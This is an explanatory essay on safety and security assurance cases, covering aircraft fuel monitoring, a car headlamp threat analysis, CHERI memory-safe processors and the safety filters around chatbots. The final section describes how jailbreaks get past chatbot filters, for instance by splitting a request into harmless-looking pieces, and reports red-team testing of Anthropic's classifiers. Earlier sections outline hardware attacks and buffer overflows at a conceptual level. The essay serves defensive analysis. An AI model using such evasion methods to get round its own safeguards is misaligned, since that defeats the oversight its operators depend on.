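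In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent component could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. If so, a measure to protect valid behaviour caused a missed threat. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and should rarely raise a false alarm. More generally, they recommend taking the properties to monitor from the system's safety case, because the mistakes are often in the detailed software requirements.

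### Simple guards around AI components

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for systems that contain AI. Engineers can assure conventional software because they know how it works, but they don't know how a large neural network works. The paper therefore proposes treating the AI component as an untrusted black box and having a guard check its output while the system runs. Where possible, the guard should be conventional software with strong assurance.

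Suppose an AI system plans deliveries and overloads a truck in one plan out of 100. A short program can add up the weights and reject any plan that exceeds the limit. If the assessor assigns a 1% probability that this program is imperfect, multiplying the two figures gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 plans that overload a truck, plus an allowance for common causes. One common cause would be a wrong weight in the database, because both the AI and the checking program would use it. The assessor needs a reliable estimate of how often the AI fails, but not an explanation of how it works.

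The approach is harder to apply when the task is harder to specify. A program can check a truck's load, but checking whether a camera image contains a pedestrian may require AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard even to define for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that some guards will have to use AI, and ask that these guards differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable.

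An AI guard is unlikely to support a claim of perfection, so the product bound no longer applies. The assessor then has two fallible channels and must find out how often they fail together, as with the AI filters around a chatbot. Testing the guard is also harder if it has to stop deliberate attacks. The 3,000 passed tests that support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 must resemble the demands the guard will meet in use, but an attacker, unlike a reactor fault, can keep trying different inputs until one gets through.

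## A road vehicle's security case: from a threat model to claims

Modern cars have Bluetooth and mobile-data connections, so an attacker may be able to reach a car's controls without touching the car. Regulators therefore expect carmakers to identify and address possible attacks. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the whole vehicle for type approval, the official clearance a model needs before sale (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). According to Japs (2024), newly produced vehicles cannot get approval in the EU from July 2024 without a valid management system.

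The standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), which replaced an earlier guide, requires an assurance case for cybersecurity. Ruddle's *Towards an ISO/SAE 21434 vehicle cybersecurity case* outlines one for a whole vehicle. The standard lists the steps of a threat analysis but does not prescribe a method for finding attacks.

CASCADE is a method for building such a case, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* describes it in detail. The method starts from assets, the data, components and communications in the vehicle worth protecting. Its levels correspond to the steps of the standard's threat analysis, so engineers can reuse work they already have to do.

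### One asset, from goal to evidence

The standard contains a worked example about headlamps, and Marques, Villela and colleagues reproduce part of it in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). When the driver turns the lights on or off, a body control unit sends a lamp request over the car's internal network to a switch that powers the lamps. A gateway connects this network to other units, including a navigation unit with Bluetooth and mobile data.

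The asset is the lamp request, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody can forge or alter it. The analysis then works from harm to cause:

- The damage scenario is that the headlamps go out at night at medium speed and the car hits a tree.
- The threat scenario is that an attacker forges a request to turn the lamps off.
- The attack path is that the attacker takes over the navigation unit through Bluetooth and sends malicious signals from it, which the gateway forwards to the lamp switch as a false "off" request.

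The example rates the feasibility of this path as medium and the impact as severe, which gives a risk value of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

CASCADE turns the scenarios around. Each threat scenario becomes a claim that the threat cannot happen, and each attack path becomes a claim that the path is closed. Applied to the lamp request, the method's rules could give the following claims:

| Level | Claim or evidence |
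|---|---|
| Top claim | The headlamp system is acceptably secure. |
| Security goal | The lamp request keeps its integrity. |
| Threat scenario | An attacker cannot turn the headlamps off with a forged lamp request. |
| Attack path | An attacker who enters through the navigation unit's Bluetooth cannot get a forged lamp request to the switch. |
| Risk treatment | A gateway rule reduces the risk of this path to an acceptable level. |
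| Requirement | The gateway drops every lamp request that comes from the navigation unit. |
| Evidence | Test results for the gateway and a review of its configuration. |

The top claim also needs a definition of "acceptably secure", which may come from regulation or company policy. A separate part of the case holds arguments that apply to all the company's products, such as one about its security policy, so that engineers need not repeat them for every component.

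Engineers need to block only one step to close an attack path, but the choice of step matters. Better Bluetooth security would block the first step but leave the mobile-data connection as another way into the navigation unit. The gateway rule blocks a later step that both routes share, so it also stops an attacker who gets into the navigation unit by an unforeseen route.

The rule in the requirements stops messages only if it is also configured in the car. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews automotive threat analysis methods and finds that they end with goals, requirements or design patterns. The implementer must then turn these into a configured rule at a particular place in the network. For the headlamp, the evidence should therefore include the gateway configuration in production cars.

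### A countermeasure can add an asset

The engineers could also protect the lamp request with a message authentication code. The body control unit would use a secret key to compute a short tag for each request, and the lamp switch would reject any request with the wrong tag. The integrity of the request would then depend on the confidentiality of the key.

Burke, Hurd and colleagues (2010) call such a dependency a trust relationship in *Trust Relationship Modeling for Software Assurance*. In their example, a safe protects a flash drive from tampering only if the security officer keeps the combination secret. Adding a guard deals with safe-crackers, but someone might distract the guard. Similarly, engineers who add a key to the headlamp system have to list it as an asset and look for attacks on it.

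Breier and Hou study attacks on the hardware that stores such keys. An attacker might infer a key from a chip's power consumption, use a voltage glitch to make the chip skip a security check, or read its memory through a debug port left open after manufacture. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. A security case that covers only the strength of the encryption would therefore miss much of what attackers have done.

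The standard gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack. Breier and Hou show that two of them rate any attack that needs physical access as "very low", whatever the hardware. Reading a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a tested secure chip.

The third method adds points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker needs. More points mean a less feasible attack. Suppose that extracting the headlamp key with specialised equipment takes an expert up to six months, but that once the expert publishes the procedure, a less skilled person can repeat it within a month. All the necessary knowledge is public, so it adds no points. The standard's example scale and risk matrix then give these results for a severe impact:

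| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Access | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert developing the attack on their own unit | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Follower working unnoticed on someone else's car | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| Follower employed in a workshop | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Follower working on their own unit | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |

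The hardware is the same in every row. Breier and Hou found the same spread for a real class of attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip's check of its software. The last row matters most if every car of a model has the same key, because an attacker can then buy a spare unit and work on it without a time limit.

Their remedy is to assume that the hardware doesn't resist an attack until the required evidence exists. Depending on how much relies on the hardware, engineers may argue that it resists, must document its resistance, or must demonstrate that resistance by testing. Like the least favourable prior for a shutdown system, this rule stops an assessor from filling a gap in the evidence with a convenient assumption.

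Taking the ratings from a public catalogue does not remove the difficulty. Marques and colleagues rate attacks using CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They give the headlamp spoofing attack a risk of 3 instead of the standard's 4, and attribute the difference to their way of calculating feasibility. But their impact rating is also lower, because it is based on the catalogue's general severity for a Bluetooth attack rather than on the crash that this attack could cause. With the highest impact rating, their matrix would also give 4.

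Their feasibility score is also flawed because it adds points for both the likelihood of an attack and the skill it requires, so an attack that needs more skill counts as more feasible. Their second example, a denial-of-service attack, matches the standard's risk value of 2 only because of this flaw. If attacks that need less skill got more points, the result would be 3.

### Can a case show that its list of threats is complete?

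Closing every listed path rules out a threat only if the list contains every path that could lead to it. The whole method depends on the sideclaim that the list is complete. Missing a path also tends to make the risk look too low, because the standard's example rates a threat's feasibility by its easiest known path. Adding a forgotten path can raise that rating but never lower it.

CASCADE includes two kinds of claim about the quality of the case. A completeness claim states that a level of the argument includes everything relevant. A confidence claim has the form "The evidence provided for claim X achieves an acceptable level of confidence." The company decides what level is acceptable. Both kinds of claim need their own evidence.

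A completeness claim can expose gaps. CASCADE considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset. Marques and colleagues take two assets from the headlamp example, the lamp request and the information about approaching cars, which gives six combinations of asset and property. Their table marks only two, the integrity of the lamp request and the availability of the information about approaching cars. An assessor who asked about the other four would soon notice that an attacker could threaten the availability of the lamp request by blocking a genuine request to turn the lamps on, which could leave a driver without headlamps in the dark.

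The same check would miss any asset left out of the table and some attacks on the assets in it. For example, someone might shine a light at the camera that detects approaching cars and fool it without sending any message over the network. Completeness claims can show that engineers filled in every part of their framework, but not that the framework covers every attack.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so an assessor has to ask what the list is supposed to be complete with respect to. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, offer four answers:

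- **A formal property.** Engineers might prove that the lamps never turn off unless the body control unit has sent a genuine request. The result is precise, but few engineers can write such properties, and automated checking often fails on large systems.
- **The attacker's capabilities.** The case might cover anyone who can inject, replay or block messages on the internal network. This includes attacks that nobody has described, but not an attacker who can also measure a chip's power consumption.
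- **Known attacks.** The case might cover every relevant entry in a catalogue. Each one is concrete enough to test, but the catalogue keeps growing.
- **Known defects.** The engineers might show that the software has none of a list of common weaknesses. This list is shorter, because many attacks exploit the same weakness.

For the headlamp, the most useful claim is probably one that states the attacker's capabilities, because it covers unknown attacks and makes its exclusions easy to challenge. The engineers should still try the known attacks, since a successful attack would show that a capability is missing from the claim or that a protection does not work.

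Comparing the results of two independent teams could also give a rough idea of how many attack paths remain unknown. Suppose one team finds 20 paths and the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, so together they have found 23 different paths. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total as 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so about two are still missing. But the estimate assumes that every path is equally easy to find. If some are hard for both teams to find, the true number is probably higher, for much the same reason that two shutdown channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

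### When a security control blocks a safety function

Availability is the part of the threat analysis most directly about valid behaviour. In the headlamp example, an attacker floods the network with messages, blocking information about approaching cars, and the lamps stay on low beam. The standard rates the impact as moderate and the feasibility as low, which gives a risk value of 2.

An availability goal covers an attacker who stops the system from working, but a security control can also stop it without an attacker. If a garage replaces the body control unit and forgets to load the new key, the lamp switch rejects every genuine request as a forgery, and the driver cannot turn the lights on. Engineers using CASCADE look for threat scenarios and attack paths, so this false block has no obvious place in the argument. They would have to add a claim, perhaps that the lamps default to on when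 the switch cannot verify a request, and test it with missing keys, delayed messages and replacement parts.

Security-informed safety brings such problems into the safety argument. Nigam and colleagues illustrate it with an airbag, whose two main hazards are failing to deploy in a crash and deploying when there is no crash. To prevent the second, the designers add a voter that fires the airbag only if both a crash sensor and a gyroscope indicate a crash.

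This voter works well against independent faults, but an attacker who can forge one signal may be able to forge the other in the same way. The voter also gives an attacker a new target, because disabling it stops the airbag from deploying in a real crash.

Nigam and colleagues derive an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to achieve a harmful result, from the safety argument. They label each hazard by whether it comes from triggering or stopping a component. In the safety argument the voter appears only as a solution to unwanted deployment, but it appears in both branches of the attack tree because an attacker can tamper with it either to fire the airbag or to prevent the airbag from firing.

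The security engineers might respond with plausibility checks on commands sent to the airbag. Safety engineers must then show that these checks will not block or delay deployment in a crash. Nigam and colleagues suggest a simple rule for finding what to review: when a measure guards against triggering a component, engineers should re-examine the hazards of stopping it. The rest of the safety argument can stay as it is. The two teams repeat the process until they accept the remaining risks.

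They treat the airbag's failure to deploy as the less serious hazard, because a seat belt may still protect the passenger. This ranking is open to dispute, because a designer who relied on it might accept a check that occasionally delays the airbag in a severe crash, where the belt alone is not enough.

Some controls serve both safety and security. A message authentication code also detects accidental corruption, so it can replace a simpler error check that the safety engineers would otherwise need. Nigam and colleagues warn that if the two teams meet only late in development, they have fewer ways to resolve conflicts such as an unreasonable delay.

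They also propose letting the security assessment change a numerical score for the safety case. In their example, belief in the safety case starts at 0.70 and rises to 0.90 if the security risk is acceptable. With no security assessment, belief falls to 0.23 and most of the score moves to uncertainty. Penalising a missing assessment makes sense, but the size of each change depends on a weight the engineers choose. A favourable security result also removes two-thirds of the existing disbelief, even if that disbelief came from an unrelated problem such as a weak sensor test.

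### What companies build and what they leave out

In *Security Assurance Cases*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020) analysed the 51 papers from 8,440 search results that met their criteria. Only 12 of these had an author from industry. The papers offered many ways to structure an argument, based on threats, requirements or stages of development, but little practical help with building and maintaining a case. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) found very little use of security cases in the literature on the car industry.

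In most of the papers, the same researchers proposed the method, built the example case and evaluated it. Studies of arguments rarely connected with studies of evidence, so a company could learn how to divide up its claims but not what evidence would support them. Few papers covered how to update a case after the product's release, or who owns the case when a supplier keeps part of the evidence confidential.

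Common evidence includes test results, code reviews and monitoring reports. Burke and colleagues also allow evidence about the development process and the engineers' experience, but this is usually weaker. Experienced engineers who followed their process might well have built a gateway that has a hidden flaw, so evidence of their experience and process does little to distinguish a flawed gateway from a sound one.

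*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* reports that individual teams within companies usually manage security evidence themselves, without a common framework for the organisation, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. One large carmaker identified 13 uses for security cases. Among the most valuable were showing compliance, checking suppliers' work, deciding whether a product was ready for release, and defending the company in court. These uses can conflict, because an assessor needs to see every unresolved doubt, while a company that may have to produce the case in court has a reason to leave doubts out.

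CASCADE's developers worked with a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who found that the method fitted the company's existing activities. A later study at a large maker of medical devices identified 17 uses for the method, but recommended a new staff role and changes to design reviews. Both studies looked at whether the method suits a company's work, but did not establish whether it finds more attacks than other methods or leads to safer products.

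### What an assessor can conclude without a number

Most security cases do not state a probability that their top claim is true. Burke and colleagues point out that safety engineers can base their calculations on the mean time before failure, whereas security involves several properties that can support or undermine one another. A run of passed tests can establish a failure rate for a reactor shutdown system, but a run of blocked attacks does not establish one, because an attacker chooses when and how to act. A newly published technique can abruptly change how feasible an attack is, and there is no reliable way to estimate the probability of an unlisted attack path.

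The ratings do not fill this gap. A risk of 4 is more urgent than a risk of 2, but it is not twice as likely or twice as harmful. Rating a threat by its easiest attack path also gives ten paths of medium feasibility the same rating as one.

The standard's four cybersecurity assurance levels describe how much work engineers should do. HORIBA MIRA (2026), a vehicle engineering company, explains that the levels provide confidence through the rigour of the process, including rules on the assessor's independence. A higher level should make mistakes less likely, but an assessor cannot tell from the level how likely they are. In the standard's example, the level depends partly on how remotely an attacker can act. Breier and Hou show that physical attacks therefore get the lowest level available for a given impact, so the attacks that most need hardware tests may get the least scrutiny.

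An assessor can still reach a useful conditional conclusion. For the headlamp, the conclusion might be that an attacker who controls the navigation unit cannot forge a lamp request, provided that the gateway has the tested configuration and there is no other route to the lamp switch. The assessor can check each condition, look for a defeater and reject the case if the evidence comes from an older gateway. They can also see which risks the company has chosen to retain. When that choice rests on assumptions, the standard requires a written reason, called a "cybersecurity claim". "Claim" has a narrower meaning here than in an assurance case.

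Some claims can have exact numbers. If the lamp request carries a 32-bit authentication tag, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. But the chance that an attacker can extract the key is a judgement about hardware and people. If the assessor puts it at 2%, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and a longer tag would not reduce it.

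## A processor that enforces memory safety: proof as evidence and old software as the test

A program written in C or C++ finds its data through pointers, numbers that give locations in memory. On an ordinary processor, little stops a faulty program from using a pointer to write past the end of the data it points to. Attackers exploit such errors to steal data or take control of the program. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) cites a Google estimate that memory-safety errors account for about 75% of the vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks, which happen before a fix is available.

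Newer languages such as Rust prevent many of these errors, but using them means rewriting old software. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, estimate that there are over 12 billion lines of open-source code in C and C++ alone. CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing in 2010, builds the protection into the processor, so most old software needs little more than recompiling. Arm has made an experimental CHERI processor called Morello, and Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, reports that a British company is developing CHERI microcontrollers.

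A CHERI pointer, called a capability, is twice the size of an ordinary one. It contains an address, the bounds of the memory it can reach, and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. A separate one-bit tag marks it as valid. Software can narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability no longer works, so an attacker cannot forge one by writing the right bits.

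### One write past the end

Suppose the heating plant's controller copies each incoming message into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. Next to the buffer is the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the copying routine finishes. An attacker sends 24 bytes. On an ordinary 64-bit processor:

1. The routine copies the first 16 bytes into the buffer.
2. It copies the other eight over the return address.
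3. The routine finishes, and the processor jumps to whatever address the attacker put in the message.

On a CHERI processor, the routine's pointer to the buffer is a capability that covers exactly 16 bytes. Before each access, the processor checks the capability's tag, permissions and bounds, and whether it is sealed (locked against changes). *PoisonCap* (2026) describes this sequence. Writes to the first 16 bytes succeed. The seventeenth is out of bounds, so the processor raises an exception and the return address stays intact. If the attacker found another way to overwrite the return address with ordinary data, the write would clear the address's tag and the processor would not jump to it.

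Bounds checks do not stop a program from using a pointer to memory it has already freed, because the address is still within bounds. CHERI systems deal with this "use after free" through revocation. They quarantine the freed memory, search for capabilities that still point to it, and invalidate them before the memory can be reused. Watson and colleagues note that this is impractical for the stack, where functions keep short-lived data, because programs reuse that memory too often.

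### What the proof covers

Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI proved a security property of Morello's instruction set, the specification of what each instruction does. They describe the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog. Their theorem is roughly that no software can obtain a capability exceeding those it could already reach. This holds until control passes to another security domain, such as the operating system.

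The team proved, for each instruction, that any capability it produces comes from its inputs by permitted operations, and that every memory access it makes has a capability with the right bounds and permissions. If no single instruction can increase a program's authority, no sequence of them can. The specification is 210,000 lines long in the language of Isabelle, the program that checked the proof. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months.

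This theorem covers every possible program, including ones that attackers have yet to write, whereas tests of a filter cover only the attacks that testers thought of. Such a proof can support a belief that a component is perfect in one respect. The work also exposed three faults in the specification that would have broken the property, and Arm fixed them before manufacturing the chip. The team's automatically generated tests also found bugs, but none that affected the protection.

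### From the theorem to a device

The researchers warn that they have not proved that "Morello is secure". To support a claim about a device in service, an assurance case needs sideclaims about the chip, the software and the attacker.

The theorem applies to the chip only if the chip matches the specification. The team did not verify that it does, and considers doing so beyond the state of the art for a processor of this size. They tested the translation from Arm's specification language into Isabelle's, but did not verify it. The theorem covers instructions running in sequence, so it leaves out interactions between processor cores. It also leaves out timing and power consumption, which can leak secrets.

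System software must also be trustworthy. The proof assumes a fixed mapping from program addresses to physical memory, no use of the privileged instructions that create capabilities, and no external debugger.

The compiler and the memory allocator must also set the right bounds. If the allocator gave the 16-byte buffer a capability covering 64 bytes, the attacker's message could overwrite other data even though the processor worked as specified. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in CheriBSD, an operating system adapted for CHERI. One macro, which drivers use to reach hardware, returns a capability to all physical memory. Developers had replaced 107 of its 401 uses with a version limited to one page.

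A compiler fault can also go unnoticed if it makes bounds too wide. In *Security by Default*, Butcher, King and Kliemann (2024) report a fault in a development version of their compiler for Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. The compiler reserved too little memory for certain objects. They found the fault when they ran their existing tests on Morello, but two standard memory-checking tools missed it. If the compiler had reserved too much memory instead, no access would have been out of bounds and CHERI would have raised no exception.

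Some bounds are deliberately wide. If the message buffer and a flag that enables remote control are fields of one structure, a capability for the whole structure lets a buffer overflow reach the flag. Tighter bounds would stop this but break more old code, because C programs often use a pointer to one field to find the rest of the structure.

Finally, the attack has to lie within the threat model, and CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks. Schreyer used an emulator to flip bits in capabilities and skip the processor's checks. One or two faults were enough for each of four kinds of attack, including a buffer overflow and a use after free. The emulator puts each fault exactly where it is needed, so the experiment does not show how hard these attacks would be on a real chip. But an attacker may be able to practise on a spare unit, as with the headlamp key, so an assurance case for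 a car or a smart meter could not simply exclude such faults. Schreyer suggests error-correcting memory and repeating the most important checks.

### How many known vulnerabilities would it block?

*Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes*, a 2025 summary by the British research funder UKRI of its CHERI programme, claims in a headline that recompiling software for CHERI would mitigate 100% of past memory-safety vulnerabilities. The text beneath gives 70% to 100%, depending on the software package. The summary also attributes about 70% of all vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors. If both figures applied to the same software, CHERI would mitigate about 49% to 70% of that software's vulnerabilities.

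Researchers produce such estimates by reading old security advisories and judging whether CHERI would have helped. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) did this for desktop software in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, and estimated mitigation rates of 91% for the X11 display system, 82% for the Qt toolkit, 43% for the KDE desktop and 100% for other supporting libraries.

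The details make these figures less impressive. Qt's 82% is nine of 11 advisories, and memory protection accounts for only four of the nine. The other five depend on dividing the software into isolated compartments, which takes redesign as well as recompiling. The study assumed that revocation was available for most dynamically allocated memory, and it counted an attack as mitigated if the program crashed instead of running the attacker's code. Watson leads the CHERI project at Cambridge, so estimates from other groups are especially useful.

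Li and colleagues at the University of Utah examined 439 vulnerabilities of all types in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, the core of each operating system. At least two people classified each one.

| Vulnerability | Number | Would CHERI block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | Yes |
| Use after free | 113 | Only with revocation |
| Other, such as missing permission checks | 172 | No |

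CHERI would block 61% with revocation and 35% without it. The lower figure applies to the CheriBSD kernel that Li and colleagues studied, which had no revocation for its own memory. They are unsure whether kernel revocation can be made practical, because kernels allocate and free memory so often. Protection against use after free is still being researched, for example in *FRESCO* (2026).

These percentages are not the probability that an attack will fail. Suppose an attacker knows five kernel vulnerabilities and CHERI blocks each with an independent probability of 61%. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. However, Li and colleagues find that CHERI blocks the most severe kinds of vulnerability, which let an attacker read or write memory at will.

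The same disagreement arose over a list of the ten most important software weaknesses. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a British defence study, counts only two that CHERI mitigates by default. Lindsay and Shaw, who work for the CHERI processor vendor Codasip, accept the count in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, but reply that attackers exploit those two more than any others.

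### Whether old software still works

The theorem is not evidence of valid behaviour, which for CHERI mainly means that existing programs still run correctly and fast enough.

Few lines of old software have to change to run on the processor. The 2021 desktop study adapted about six million lines in three staff-months by changing 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines, and Li and colleagues report that the main work took seven months. In Faily's study, one team changed 39 lines to adapt a 217,000-line library, but Faily warns that such counts leave out the time needed to find which lines to change.

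Code tends to break where programmers have made assumptions about pointers:

- Old C programs often store pointers in ordinary integers, which have no room for bounds or a tag.
- A sorting routine that moves pointers around in memory has to preserve their tags.
- CMake, a common build tool, used pointer size to recognise 64-bit platforms and was confused by CHERI's 128-bit pointers.
- Adding zero to a function pointer is harmless on an ordinary processor but clears the tag on Morello, as Butcher and colleagues found.

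Language runtimes that generate machine code as they run, such as JavaScript engines, need much more work. Successful compilation is also weak evidence that a program works. In 2024, CheriBSD offered about 10,000 memory-safe packages, compared with 24,000 ordinary ones. Some had passed extensive tests, but for others Watson and colleagues knew only that they compiled.

The lowest slowdown they report for Morello's design, after some retuning, is 5.7% on part of a standard benchmark. They project 1.8% to 3% for a mature processor, while Lindsay and Shaw cite recent benchmarks with an average slowdown of 3.8%. The measured figure covers bounds checking but not revocation, and individual programs can slow down much more. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) notes that doubling the pointer size halves the cache capacity for workloads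 made up largely of pointers. One of Faily's teams at times saw a 35% drop in network throughput, although the cause could have been CHERI, the Morello prototype or a mistake in adapting the software.

Faily's study followed 15 teams that spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to Morello. They named six kinds of obstacle: missing software dependencies, scarce knowledge, missing tools, slower performance, an unstable platform, and old code that was hard to adapt. Lindsay and Shaw reply that Morello was a research prototype whose hardware had less verification than a commercial chip, and that newer processors and software have solved many of these problems.

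That is a reasonable answer on stability, but certification remains difficult. Faily notes that the open-source software that CHERI relies on lacks the requirements and design records that aviation standards require. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption*, an assessment by the industry's own association, still lists certification gaps and limited chip production among the main barriers. The teams also relied mostly on functional tests and did little security testing, so their experience is better evidence about valid behaviour than about missed threats.

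### When stopping is the hazard

When CHERI detects a violation, the program stops unless its developers have provided another response. Stopping may be a nuisance in an image viewer, but Faily warns that it could be a safety hazard in other systems. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, have to keep working.

The hazard can arise without an attacker. Suppose the heating controller has always read one byte past the end of a table and ignored the result. The error was harmless on the old processor, but on a CHERI processor it stops the controller. One of Faily's teams was similarly concerned that an unexpected operating condition could trigger an exception that nobody had planned for.

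Butcher and colleagues wrote software that converts the hardware exception into an ordinary Ada exception at the point where the violation occurred, so the program can handle it and recover. Only the affected task has to stop. They argue that this recovery helps with airworthiness security rules, which require an aircraft's security case to address loss of service as well as stolen or corrupted data.

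Recovery from one violation may not be enough. Suppose the heating controller takes two seconds to restart and the plant can safely run for five seconds without it. A single bad message does no harm, but an attacker who sends one every second can keep the controller down indefinitely. The assurance case therefore has to add four claims:

1. Every task has a safe response to a violation and completes it in time.
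2. An interrupted task leaves no half-finished command or inconsistent data.
3. Repeated violations cannot keep an essential function out of service.
4. Violations are rare in normal operation.

Engineers can test the first three by deliberately causing violations in each task. Because the fourth is a claim about a rate, like the rate of needless reactor trips, long periods of running without a violation can support it. *ESBMC* (2026) describes a verification tool that applies CHERI's checks to a program's source code, which engineers can use to look for violations before deployment. There is little established practice for handling these errors, and the IoT Security Foundation has listed as an open question whether documented design patterns for doing so exist.

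### Confidence when the main evidence is a proof

An assessor has little reason to doubt the theorem itself, because Isabelle relies on a small core program to check each step. The doubt about the device comes almost entirely from the assumptions. Suppose the claim is that nobody can take over the heating controller by making it write outside its message buffer, and the assessor has these doubts:

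| What has to be true | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The theorem holds for the specification | 0.1% |
| The chip matches the specification | 2% |
| System software meets the proof's conditions | 3% |
| The compiler and allocator set the right bounds | 4% |
| The attacker cannot cause physical faults | 5% |

The doubts add up to 14.1%, so the assessor can be at least 85.9% confident in the claim. Removing all doubt about the theorem would raise this only to 86%. Moving the controller into a locked room might reduce the doubt about physical faults to 1%, which would raise confidence to 89.9%.

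These percentages are judgements. If an assessor cannot justify one of them, narrowing the claim is better than inventing a number. If the claim covers only attackers who send messages over the network and cannot cause physical faults, the last row no longer applies and confidence is at least 90.9%. The plant's owners must then decide whether they can accept a claim that excludes attackers who can open the cabinet.

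## Filters around a chatbot: missed attacks, refused requests and overlapping layers

A processor can check exactly whether a pointer is within its bounds, but no comparable rule separates a dangerous answer about chemistry from a harmless one. Companies that run chatbots therefore rely on filters that judge meaning and sometimes get it wrong. The chatbot is a large language model, which its developer has usually trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway.

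An input filter reads the user's request before the model does, and an output filter reads the model's answer before the user does. Some filters instead read the model's internal signals while it writes. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey these "guardrails" and point out that a jailbreak has to get past both the filter and the model's own training. Two rates describe the filter:

- The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through.
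- The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks.

Wang and colleagues also define an attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer. If a filter passes 20% of attacks and the model refuses half of those, the attack success rate is 10%. A reader who sees only that figure could think the filter blocked 90% of attacks, when it blocked 80% and the model refused another 10%.

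### Anthropic's two generations of filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the developers generate many training examples from these rules and use the examples to train one classifier that reads requests and another that reads answers as the model writes them.

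According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would have beaten the model alone. They added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests.

The human testing and the refusal figure come from different versions, though. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many requests. A later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, was similarly robust in synthetic evaluations. An assurance case that combined the prototype's human testing with the later version's refusal rate would not accurately describe either version.

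Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. They had found that attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces, or get an answer that looked harmless to a filter that had not read the request. Their first remedy was a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. This cost 50% more to run, so they built a cheaper system with two stages:

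1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores every exchange. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate small language model reads the exchange too. The system combines both scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe can raise many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a second check.

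| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system needs about 1% extra computation and calls its 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% published for the original system. Compared with the first-generation filters in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

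The 0.05% refusal rate is also an average over a month of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of requests were about biology and all the refusals fell on them, one in 20 biology requests would be refused.

The evidence on missed attacks comes from paid testers, who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if that single strategy got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, the testers found one serious vulnerability and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

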